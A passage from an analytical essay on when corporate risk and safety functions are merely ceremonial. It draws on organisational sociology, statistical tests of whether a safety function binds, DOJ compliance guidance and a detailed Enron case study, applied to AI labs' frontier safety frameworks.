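# Ceremonial risk and safety functions in banks, Enron and Boeing as precedents for AI labs

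## What a ceremonial safety function is

By 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers had roughly 450 professionals in its central risk management group, which people in the industry widely regarded as among the best, according to the inquiry into the bank's collapse that September (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*).

A safety function is the people, committees and rules that a firm sets up to limit the risks it takes. Lehman's group is one example, and ethics offices and compliance departments also count. A safety function is ceremonial if the firm shows it to regulators, investors or the public but it does not change what the firm decides. The record of the firm's decisions could settle whether a function is ceremonial, but outsiders seldom see it. Head count and reputation cannot settle this, because a firm can have plenty of both whether or not its safety function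 is ceremonial.

The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, where calling a function "ceremonial" does not mean that its staff are pretending. They may be capable, honest and very busy.

### Why firms build structures that do not govern their work

The traditional view, which goes back to Max Weber, is that organisations add departments and procedures because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, thought this explanation was incomplete. Researchers kept finding organisations where staff often broke the rules, managers made decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. If the formal structure was not coordinating the work, there had to be another reason why organisations had so much formal structure.

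Their explanation was legitimacy. Over time people come to take certain structures, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, for granted as marks of a properly run organisation. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people accept them without checking whether the structure works, though it may well work. A firm with the expected structures finds it easier to get loans, investment and trust, and a firm without them looks negligent. Safety is one of their examples. An organisation needs safety rules and a safety department, and it needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because otherwise it risks charges of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state. Economic analysis is another example. Even if nobody in the firm reads or believes the analysts' reports, the reports reassure investors, and if the plan fails the managers can point to them as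 proof that they acted prudently. A risk report could serve the same purpose.

The general rules that earn a firm legitimacy may not suit the particular work it does. An inspection that makes sense on paper, for example, may delay a delivery for no benefit that anyone on the spot can see. The firm could refuse to follow the rule, but it would lose the legitimacy that came with it. It could follow the rule rigidly, but its dealings with customers and suppliers would suffer. It could admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise to reform, but either would concede that the present structure is not valid. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations that depend heavily on legitimacy mostly keep the structure and let the work depart from it. This gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does is called decoupling.

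Organisations maintain decoupling in several ways. Managers delegate the awkward activities to professionals and stop looking at them closely. They describe goals in terms of activity, so that a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, and data on results become hard to find. Inspection becomes a ritual. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and few of them check, because checking would signal distrust. Meyer and Rowan list boards of trustees, accrediting agencies and government agencies among the outsiders who take an organisation's credentials at face value, so the directors and regulators who are supposed to detect decoupling help to sustain it. Meyer and Rowan also insist that the good faith involved is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

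How ceremonial an organisation can become depends on how easily outsiders can judge its product. Customers can inspect a car, and regulators can condemn a bad one. Nobody can inspect a school leaver that way, so people judge a school by its certificates and curriculum. Safety functions seem as hard to judge as schools, or harder, because their product is the absence of accidents, and a year without a disaster looks the same whether the function prevented one or the firm was lucky.

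The 1977 article is theoretical, though. Meyer and Rowan illustrate their propositions with schools, hospitals and firms and suggest studies that could test them, but they do not measure how common decoupling is. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good overall, and later researchers have described ceremonial structures that began to serve their stated purpose. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that some safety functions are ceremonial, but it cannot identify which ones.

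It also does not fully explain why firms in the same business end up with such similar structures. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell traced the similarity to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others whose approval a firm needs. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy firms that appear to know what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share a training and carry the same idea of a proper department from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell found it paradoxical that managers who each act rationally to change their organisations make them more and more alike.

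The fact that every serious firm has a safety function is weak evidence that these functions work, because firms would converge on a structure that merely looked right, as well as on one that worked, if nobody could tell the difference. How closely copying and decoupling are connected is less clear than the theory suggests. Boxenbaum's review of this literature, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, lists the causal links between them among the questions that remain unexamined.

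### Rules that people ignore and rules that do not work

Policy-practice decoupling means that a rule exists but people do not follow it, as when people smoke in a room with a No Smoking sign. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers under control, and one accepted way to do so was to adopt a programme for buying back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* followed these programmes over six years. Some firms bought the shares, while others formally adopted a programme but left it more or less symbolic. Decoupling is unusually easy to check here because researchers can compare the announcement with the share purchases recorded in the accounts. They would have much less evidence for checking whether a company kept a promise to weigh safety before launching a product.

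In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule, but it does not reduce the risk it was meant to reduce. Suppose a school adopts a new method of teaching reading. Every teacher uses it, and the head teacher checks that they do, but the children read no better than before.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential of the two. They reason that once outsiders demand accounts of what an organisation does, an ignored policy looks like a moral failure and no longer earns legitimacy, so organisations have a strong motive to carry out their policies. Outsiders find it much harder to ask whether those policies achieve anything. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, an interview study of AI ethics workers, summarise the conditions that Bromley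 and Powell think favour means-ends decoupling: outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and outside demands come from many directions. The claim that this form is now more common is better read as an informed judgement than as a count, because it rests on a review and critique of earlier research.

Hiring people who believe in the cause does not necessarily close the gap, which makes the second of those conditions a little surprising. These people carry out the reviews, write up the findings and persuade colleagues to take part, and they can see and count all of this work. If nobody can measure the effect on the risk itself, people gradually come to treat the completed review as the evidence that the product is safe. No one has to lie for this to happen, so an auditor will not detect it by looking for cynics.

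According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor work whose results are unclear grow more complex internally, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. These symptoms are ambiguous warning signs, because an organisation that is honestly learning to manage an unfamiliar risk will also revise its rules a lot and hire more people to apply them. More recent work on corporate social responsibility, such as *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), therefore focuses on how a company's activities affect the environment and society, whereas earlier studies mostly looked at whether the company carried them out.

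People can ignore a rule without anybody having planned it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. The firms all faced the same pressures from stakeholders but separated policy from practice in different ways. Where the firm knew much more than its stakeholders, managers who did this tended to do it deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. Where stakeholders wanted incompatible things, the gap emerged without a plan, and how it developed depended on how far managers agreed about the situation. A company can easily be in both positions at once. Motive is therefore a poor place to begin an assessment, because it is hard to establish from outside and people bear the risk whatever the motive was.

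The two kinds of decoupling call for different evidence. To find a policy-practice gap, an investigator compares what the firm did with what its rule required. To find a means-ends gap, the investigator also needs some independent way to judge whether the risk went down. Some cases fall in between. A rule may delay a product for a month of tests but leave the risk unchanged because the tests check for the wrong thing. Strictly speaking, that safety function is not ceremonial, since it changed a decision.

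### What vague law adds

A legal duty is harder to ignore than a voluntary policy, but it can still leave organisations to decide what compliance means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this in American employment law. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations about her research, summarises her 1992 article on the Civil Rights Act. The Act made it illegal to discriminate against people by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

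An employer in that position needs to show that it is paying attention to the law, and the obvious way is to adopt an antidiscrimination policy or set up an office with the right name. Either one shows attention whether or not it changes who gets hired. *Working Law*, Edelman's later book, examines how courts treat such policies. Courts that accept them without examining whether they are effective adopt the firms' own definition of compliance and end up condoning practices that fall well short of the law's ideals.

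Edelman studied discrimination, a harm frequent enough that researchers can at least count hires and promotions. Rare disasters give researchers less to count, so a symbolic structure would probably last longer before anyone exposed it.

### What AI labs have built

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built safety functions within a few years. Their safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards. The labs have also published frontier safety frameworks, policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires a safeguard or a stop, typically the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The evaluation group METR introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI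 Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All twelve policies described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, which can include oversight by outside parties or by the board of directors, usually through a committee. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading labs with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required, and adds that the labs themselves define safety and judge whether they have achieved it.

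These frameworks seem to have spread much as DiMaggio and Powell would have predicted. One company piloted the idea in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework at a summit in Seoul the following May. Legal pressure came later. California's 2025 Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The requirement to comply addresses policy-practice decoupling, because a lab that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But developers still choose their own thresholds, though they must describe how they define and assess them. This is close to the situation Edelman described, and it leaves room for means-ends decoupling.

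Labs also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, five of them from 2026. These revisions could be what Bromley and Powell call perpetual reform, or they could be a company adjusting to models that change every few months. Readers can't tell which from the published text. The text may also make a lab's governance look weaker than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored these documents, cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance.

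## How to test whether a safety function constrains its firm

A safety function constrains a firm if the firm takes less risk than it would without one. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done without it, so an investigator has to look for occasions when the safety staff and the rest of the firm disagreed, and find out who got their way.

The investigator should start by writing down what the function was meant to stop, in terms specific enough that the function could fail. For example, the investigator could write "no release of a model that gives novices real help with biological weapons" rather than "promoting responsible innovation", which is too vague to fail. This is best done before reading the record, because nearly every safety function has achieved something, and the investigator may be tempted to decide afterwards that this was its purpose.

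The next step is to find the occasions when safety staff objected or the firm reached a limit. Some of these are formal votes, but an objection may also be an email asking for two more weeks of tests or a warning that somebody cut from the slides before a board meeting.

The investigator then looks at what the firm did after the objection. It may have cancelled, changed or delayed the project, or decided that the rule did not apply. It may also have overridden the objection by going ahead anyway, or granted a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from the rule in that one case. Plans made before the objection are especially useful for judging whether it had any effect. If a lab postpones a release "for safety reasons", but the computers needed to run the model would not have been ready any sooner, the objection did not delay the release.

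The firm's reasons are worth examining only after it is clear whether its decision changed. People can always supply a reason after the fact, and a good explanation can distract from checking for a change.

### When a limit binds

Many safety functions work through limits, such as a cap on how much a bank may lend against property. A binding limit is one that changes the decision when the firm reaches it. Let x* be the exposure that a firm would choose if it had no limit, x the exposure it actually takes, and L the limit. If the firm obeys a fixed limit, then

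x = min(x*, L).

A limit L makes no difference to a firm if the exposure it wants, x*, is below L. If x* is above L and the firm stops at L, the limit has reduced its exposure by x* − L. For example, a bank that wants $3 billion of property loans and stops at a limit of $2 billion has $1 billion less at risk.

Now suppose the managers raise the limit to $3 billion as soon as the loans reach $2 billion. The bank ends up with the $3 billion it wanted. If managers raise L whenever x reaches it, x equals x* every time and L constrains nothing, much as happened when Lehman's managers raised the bank's limits before 2008. The bank can still report no breaches, because exposure never exceeds the limit in force that day, so such a report is poor evidence that the limit works. The history of the limit is more informative, especially any refused requests for an increase.

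A firm can have good reasons to raise a limit, such as having more capital to absorb losses. It helps to know whether anyone gave the reason before the firm reached the limit, and whether the person who approved the increase also wanted the extra exposure. A limit that is later raised can still constrain the firm temporarily. If every increase takes three months to approve, the firm spends those months at the lower exposure and misses some opportunities.

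x* is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. A firm that stays well below its limit may be cautious, its limit may be far too high, or its traders may have stopped proposing deals they know would exceed it. Budgets and early business plans give some idea of what the firm wanted. Exposures clustered just under the limit suggest that the limit constrains the firm.

The thresholds in frontier safety frameworks work a little differently, because a lab measures how dangerous a model is instead of choosing an amount of danger. The threshold binds if the lab would have released the model as it stood, but holds it back or adds safeguards because the measurement came out too high. The lab can loosen this limit by raising the threshold or by changing the test so that the same model scores lower. An investigator who checks only the wording of the threshold will miss a change to the test.

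### What silence proves

Often the record contains no objections. How much this proves depends on how many reviews there were and how often a sound safety function would have objected. Without that information, managers may take the lack of objections as a sign that the products are safe, and critics may take it as a sign that the reviewers are useless.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sound safety function would object to 10% of launches. If the reviews are independent, the chance of no objection in n reviews is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 59% for five reviews and 1.5% for 40, so a sound function could easily go five reviews without objecting but would be very unlikely to go 40.

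The other possibility is a ceremonial function that never objects to anything. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the function is ceremonial at about 63% after five reviews without an objection, and above 98% after 40. The chance that a sound function would never object falls below 5% only at 29 reviews, which would take almost six years at a lab that launched five major models a year. A short clean record therefore proves little either way.

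I would not lean hard on the 10%, though.

If a sound safety function should object to only 2% of launches, it would raise no objections in 40 reviews about 45% of the time. The investigator has to justify the expected objection rate, perhaps by having outside experts review a sample of the same launches without knowing the original verdicts. The reviews also may not be independent. If the 40 reviews covered eight models in five similar versions each, they may provide little more evidence than eight reviews would. Even a function that should object to 10% of launches would pass eight in a row about 43% of the time. A lack of objections can even be a sign of success, if engineers drop dangerous plans early because they expect the reviewers to reject them. Abandoned drafts would show whether this happened.

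The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Statisticians use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if an event has not occurred in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3/n. Forty releases without a serious accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 7.5%, or about one release in 13. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about the harms of medical treatments, reserves the rule for samples above 30. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long, and similar questions are useful when a lab reports no incidents.

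### Four diagnoses

Several things could explain why a firm took a risk that its safety function was meant to stop, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The safety function may have no power. Its staff see the problem and object, but managers go ahead, so the record contains many objections followed by overrides. Hiring more staff would mostly produce more objections that managers ignore. The staff need authority, such as the right to stop a launch or to take a dispute directly to the board. Overrides alone don't prove that the function has no power, because reviewers are sometimes wrong, and a firm whose reviewers object to half of its launches probably should overrule some of them. A firm with no overrides may have reviewers who object only when they know that managers will agree.

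Alternatively, the safety function may have been captured by the people it checks. Its staff might depend on those people for bonuses or promotion, or might have come to share their views. The staff have the evidence but do not object, or they soften the objection before it reaches anyone senior. Early drafts of their reports may be more critical than the final versions. Giving them a veto would not help, because they would not use it. The firm has to change who appoints, pays and promotes them, or bring in reviewers who are independent of the business.

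Even a safety function with power and independence can measure the wrong thing, a failure called means-ends decoupling. This failure is the hardest to see in the firm's own records, which may look excellent until an accident happens. Tests by outsiders, near misses, or a comparison of past forecasts with actual outcomes may reveal it sooner, and the remedy is better measurement.

Finally, the function may be effective even if an accident has happened. A function that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% will still sometimes fail to prevent one. Investigators can find faults in almost any safety function after an accident, and if they study only failures, they can't tell which of those faults also exist in firms that had no accident. An effective function needs its budget and authority protected, and reorganising it could make it worse.

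The diagnoses can overlap, and one can turn into another. Staff who lose every argument eventually stop arguing, so a function with no power may look captured. Old emails and former employees may show that staff used to object.

### What American prosecutors ask

When a company commits a crime, American prosecutors have to judge whether its compliance programme is real. The programme's quality can affect whether they charge the company, how large a penalty they seek and what obligations they impose afterwards, so companies have a strong incentive to display an impressive one. *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is the Department of Justice's latest general guidance on making this judgement. Prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and power to function effectively, and works in practice. They are also to determine whether the company has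 properly implemented, staffed, reviewed and revised the programme, or whether it is only a "paper program".

Some of the detailed questions are very close to the binding-limit test. Prosecutors ask how the company responded when compliance staff raised concerns, including whether it stopped, modified or looked harder at any deals. They ask whether managers refused requests for resources, and on what grounds. They ask about staff turnover, who sets the pay of compliance staff, and whether senior managers sit in when those staff meet the directors. They also ask whether the company spends far more on technology for finding business opportunities than on technology for detecting risks. The Department of Justice describes these questions as neither a checklist nor a formula, since a small company can reasonably have a simpler programme than a large one.

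The records that answer these questions differ in how easily an outsider can get them.

| Question | Records that help to answer it | What an outsider can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Policies, risk assessments, training materials, reporting procedures | Published policies, but seldom the full risk assessments |
| Does it have enough resources and power? | Budgets, refused requests, turnover, pay, reporting lines, board minutes | Disclosed reporting lines, visible departures, accounts from former staff |
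| Does it work in practice? | Objections and the decisions that followed, overrides, waivers, audits, analyses of past failures | Public incidents and whatever the firm publishes about them; more after a lawsuit or official inquiry |

The records that outsiders can get most easily are the least useful for this test. A journalist with a published policy and a list of departures can seldom show that a function is ceremonial, and a lab that publishes only its policy has not shown that the function works. In both cases, it remains unknown whether the function constrains the firm. Directors are much better placed to find out because they can ask for every objection from the past two years and the decision that followed each one. An employee may know one such case in detail but not whether it was typical.

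Even prosecutors, who can subpoena some records and testimony, might not see a company's confidential legal advice. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* generally bars them from demanding that advice in exchange for cooperation credit. To earn the credit, the company must still disclose the relevant facts, including those its lawyers gathered. If a lab ran its safety disputes through its lawyers, an investigator might learn what the lab did without learning all of the advice behind it.

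On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced additional guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are to apply the same three questions to these companies. They are also to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around its use of AI, and of what the system did. The test in this section needs a record of warnings and the decisions that followed. But the new guidance creates no legal obligations and requires no particular way of keeping records, so a lab with no log of objections would not be breaking it, though it would probably find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that its programme worked. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate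 use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a related warning that instructions to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves to establish effectiveness.

The Department's questions are about crime, so they need some adapting before anyone uses them to test an AI lab's safety function. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal, and a lab could have an excellent programme against bribery but nothing that would stop such a release. Prosecutors also ask how a company measures its programme's effectiveness but do not prescribe the measure, so a safety function that measures the wrong thing could do well on many of their questions.

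Detecting a problem should count for less when judging an AI lab's safety function. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors that misconduct alone does not prove a compliance programme ineffective, and that catching it in time to put it right is a strong sign that the programme was working. That is sensible for bribery, where a company can dismiss the people responsible and report the crime. But a lab that discovers a model is dangerous after publishing its weights, the files needed to run it, can't get the copies back.

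## Enron's code of ethics and transaction controls

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had a code of ethics and four official values: respect, integrity, communication and excellence. It also had a Risk Assessment and Control group under a chief risk officer, Richard Buy. A former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school chaired the board's audit committee.

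According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the code's conflict-of-interest rule barred full-time staff from owning part of, or sharing in the profits of, any business that dealt with Enron. The chairman and chief executive could allow an exception only if the employee disclosed the interest in writing and he found that it did not "adversely affect the best interests of the Company".

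Some staff broke the rule. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had interests in partnerships that dealt with Enron. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) found no evidence that Kopper had permission, yet he certified in writing that he was complying with the code, most recently in September 2000. This was ordinary policy-practice decoupling. Fastow obtained permission for his own partnerships, which caused Enron far more damage.

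Enron's board commissioned the Powers investigation in October 2001, as the company was collapsing. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, so the passages that judge the board give only the views of William Powers and Raymond Troubh, who joined the board afterwards. The investigators could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow declined to answer most of their questions. Baird and Picker (2002) reprint the chapter on oversight for law students in *Enron*. The chapter traces each control from the board's decision to what became of it.

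### What Fastow's partnerships did

Enron needed a good credit rating to keep its trading business going, so its managers wanted to report steady profits and little debt. In 1999 Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed a partnership called LJM1, and later a larger one called LJM2. He would manage and partly own both while keeping his job at Enron. Outside investors, many of them banks, would supply most of the money.

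The partnerships bought assets that Enron wanted off its books, often just before the end of a reporting period. In the second half of 1999 they bought interests in seven assets. Enron later bought back five, some within months, and the partnerships profited every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that, in three of these deals, Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships from loss. If it had, Enron should probably not have treated those deals as sales.

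The partnerships also helped Enron to "hedge" its investments. In a real hedge, a company pays an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron had bought shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, for $10 million. By May 1999 they were worth about $300 million, but Enron could not sell them before the end of the year. LJM1 set up an entity that promised to cover any fall in their price. The entity's main asset was Enron stock, supplied by Enron, so if Rhythms shares fell, Enron would in effect be paying itself.

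Accounting rules let Enron treat a special-purpose entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it and kept at risk an investment worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Fastow's partnerships were meant to provide that outside investment.

### Three waivers

Enron's board first considered letting Fastow run LJM1 at a special meeting held by telephone on 28 June 1999, where it ratified the decision of Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, to allow it. Directors had received the papers by fax three days earlier. The finance committee would normally have reviewed them first but had not. The meeting lasted one hour and also covered a stock split, more shares for the staff compensation plan, a new corporate jet, a power plant in the Middle East and a reorganisation of the company.

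Directors later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had thought they were approving a single low-risk deal, and that an outside accounting firm had judged it fair. The firm delivered its opinion in August, about seven weeks after the deal closed.

The second waiver, for LJM2, came in October 1999. This time the finance committee discussed the conflict of interest at a 90-minute meeting, and its chairman remembered the discussion as vigorous. But Fastow had already arranged for the investment bank Merrill Lynch to market the partnership, and it released the offering document the day after the board met. The document named Kopper and another of Fastow's subordinates, Ben Glisan, as principals, though neither had a waiver. It also advertised their access to inside information about Enron. One director received a copy in the post and threw it away unread. The board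 granted the third waiver, for LJM3, in October 2000 with even less debate, but that partnership was never formed.

Two directors argued at the Senate hearing that the board had "applied" the code rather than waived it. They had a point about the wording, since the code allowed exceptions, but all three presentations to the board had explicitly asked for a waiver. It is harder to say whether anybody had good grounds for finding that Enron's interests were safe.

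The idea of asking the board for approval may have come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. In May 1999 an Andersen accounting specialist wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, that the plan was terrible from a business point of view and that no sane director would approve it. Duncan agreed and replied that Andersen would insist on the board's approval. The directors took comfort in knowing that Andersen would review the deals, so each was relying on the other to catch a problem.

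### What became of each control

The board asked for few controls over LJM1 because it believed the terms were already fixed. It did require Lay or Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, to approve any change to them. The terms changed within weeks, and Powers and colleagues found no evidence that either man had approved the changes. The board adopted more controls for LJM2 and kept adding to them until early 2001.

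Enron's board relied most on the requirement that Buy and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, review and approve every deal. Neither man set up a procedure for identifying all the deals, and some, including repurchases of assets, apparently never reached them. Causey said he mainly checked whether the right people in the business unit had signed. Buy said he mainly evaluated Enron's risk. The directors believed that both men were examining the deals much more closely. From October 2000 they also believed that Skilling approved every deal. His signature is missing from many of the forms, and he said he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed, so his signature would have added no independent opinion.

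Causey and Buy both invoked their right not to incriminate themselves at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), although they had spoken to the committee's investigators.

The forms, called approval sheets, had check marks already printed in the boxes that showed compliance with various controls. Signers were supposed to certify that the marks were accurate. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, so a deal could pass if Enron had asked nobody. The sheets did not require evidence that staff had looked for another buyer. Executives signed the sheet for one large deal in May and June 2000, although its closing documents were dated 18 April. They signed the sheet for another deal about six months after it closed. The investigators could not find sheets for some deals.

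Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, tried to fix this process. In March 2001 he wrote to Buy and Causey asking for a more rigorous test of fairness and a more active search for other buyers. He also tried several times to get Skilling's signature, without success.

The audit committee was supposed to review the year's deals every February. In 2000 it received a single page that listed eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, although there had been ten. In 2001 it received two pages that listed twelve. Powers and colleagues reported that the reviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes, while the Senate subcommittee put them at 15 to 30. Even half an hour would have left only two and a half minutes for each deal on the 2001 list. No member asked to see an approval sheet. In October 2000 the finance committee decided to do its own quarterly reviews, but it did only one. When no report arrived for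 its May 2001 meeting, its chairman assumed that there had been no deals.

The finance committee also asked the compensation committee to find out what Fastow was earning from the partnerships. The compensation committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all the top executives. He did not name Fastow because he wanted to avoid gossip. She did not provide the figures, and he let the matter drop. Skilling received only a handwritten note from Fastow.

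In October 2001, after a newspaper reported Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him to ask how much he had made. Fastow said he had received $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day. Asking Fastow about his profits was probably the control with the best chance of changing what Enron did, because the directors needed only one number and no accounting expertise. The board's quick reaction is imperfect evidence of this, though, because Enron was already in the newspapers and regulators were asking questions. The same directors might have been more forgiving a year earlier.

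Nobody who reported to Fastow was supposed to negotiate for Enron against his partnerships. Enron did more than 20 deals with the two partnerships. In at least 13 of its deals with LJM2, according to the chapter in Baird and Picker, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow directly or indirectly. Some Enron employees worked for the partnerships from their usual desks, next to colleagues acting for Enron. Fastow also knew which assets Enron was keen to sell and how soon it needed to.

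### The Raptor shortfall

The most damaging deals were four hedging vehicles called the Raptors, which Enron set up in 2000. LJM2 invested $30 million in each one and received about $40 million back within six months, before the vehicle did any hedging. After that, almost everything the vehicle could use to pay Enron was a claim on Enron's own stock or, in one case, on stock in a company Enron had created.

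Let V be the losses that a vehicle has promised to cover and A the value of its assets. The vehicle is short by

max(0, V − A).

Suppose the vehicle owes Enron $500 million and holds $600 million of Enron stock, so it can pay. If the stock loses a third of its value, the vehicle has only $400 million and is $100 million short, even if the investments have not fallen any further. In late 2000 and early 2001, Enron's investments and its stock price both fell, so the amount the vehicle owed rose while its assets shrank.

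When the committees met in February 2001, two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay. By the end of March the shortfall was $504 million. Causey and Buy received a daily report on it, but neither appears to have told the board. Enron would have had to record the loss that quarter, but its managers instead put contracts for more than $800 million of additional Enron stock into the Raptors and let the stronger ones support the weaker ones. Enron recorded a loss of only $36.6 million.

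The vehicles' ability to pay was supposed to limit how much loss Enron could keep out of its profits. When the losses reached that limit, managers raised it. Buy said he knew of the changes but was not involved in reviewing them. Other employees said that Skilling, who had just become chief executive, took an intense interest in the problem. Skilling denied this.

The directors said they knew nothing about the restructuring. They seem not to have known the details, but in April 2001 the finance committee received a chart, made at its chairman's request, that showed how many Enron shares the Raptors might require. The chart mentioned a restructuring in the first quarter, and no director remembered asking what it was.

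Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001 and took a pre-tax charge of $710 million. Excluding that charge, it had reported pre-tax earnings of about $1.5 billion over the previous five quarters. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

### A test of price for deals without substance

Enron's controls assumed that a business unit owned something valuable, wanted the best price for it and might be tempted to sell too cheaply to Fastow. Some deals fit that description, and in those Buy's staff did useful work by comparing the sale price with what Enron had originally paid. In the Raptors, however, Enron was mostly transferring risk to itself, and Powers and colleagues doubted that anything was really being bought or sold. Even if Enron had followed every control perfectly, a fair price would not have turned such a deal into a real hedge, and Enron's reported profits would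 still have been misleading.

This is means-ends decoupling, and it underlay the policy-practice failures. Some prices were also unfair, and Fastow and his investors made tens of millions of dollars at Enron's expense. Better enforcement might have saved Enron that money without exposing the much larger losses it was hiding.

The board had the information it needed to notice this. When the finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, the corporate secretary's notes included the line "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". The first risk on the list shown to the committee was "accounting scrutiny", with a note that Causey and Andersen had reviewed the deal. Causey's review was a poor safeguard because his own department had helped produce the deals.

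### People who raised the alarm

Jeff McMahon, Enron's treasurer, reported to Fastow and also had to negotiate against him. In March 2000 he went to Skilling. According to McMahon's notes for the meeting, he was under pressure to agree to a deal he thought was bad for shareholders, and resisting Fastow affected people's bonuses. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted another job at Enron, away from the partnerships, and neither man told Lay or the board.

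Glisan, who had helped design the first Raptor, succeeded McMahon. That spring Glisan received about $1 million on an investment of $5,800 in a partnership connected with LJM1, without the permission the code required. McMahon's transfer therefore removed a critic and gave his job to someone with a private interest in keeping Fastow happy, although Glisan said Fastow never asked him for a favour in return.

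In September 2000 Stuart Zisman, a lawyer in one of Enron's divisions, warned in a memo that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad, and that this might look like cooking the books. His superiors thought he was wrong about the investments and took no further action.

The best-known warning came in August 2001 from Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow. She wrote to Lay, at first anonymously, that she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", and she singled out the Raptors. Lay met her for an hour and ordered an investigation by Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had advised on the deals. Enron and the firm agreed that the lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. Apart from Watkins, the lawyers formally interviewed only senior people at Enron and Andersen, most of whom had a stake in the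 findings.

Vinson & Elkins reported in writing on 15 October that Enron had generally followed its procedures and that no wider investigation was necessary. The next day Enron announced the losses from the Raptors. Powers and colleagues, who did examine the deals in detail, concluded that Watkins's letter had some facts wrong but was right about several of the main problems. The letter came too late to prevent the deals, which were all complete except for their termination. The outside directors heard about an anonymous employee's concerns in October but did not see the letter until after the collapse had begun.

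### Arthur Andersen's doubts

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, a little over half of it for consulting. Andersen had also helped design the Raptors, so its auditors were checking work their own firm had been paid to do.

Andersen internally placed Enron in its highest category of client risk in both 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, fourteen of its partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and how much he earned from the partnerships, and decided to keep Enron. They also reportedly agreed to suggest that the board set up a special committee to check whether the deals were fair. A week later, two of those partners attended a meeting of Enron's audit committee. They reported no material weaknesses and said that Andersen's opinion on Enron's internal controls would be clean. The audit committee reportedly met them without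 Enron's managers present and asked about any concerns. There is no evidence that the partners mentioned Fastow's partnerships as a problem.

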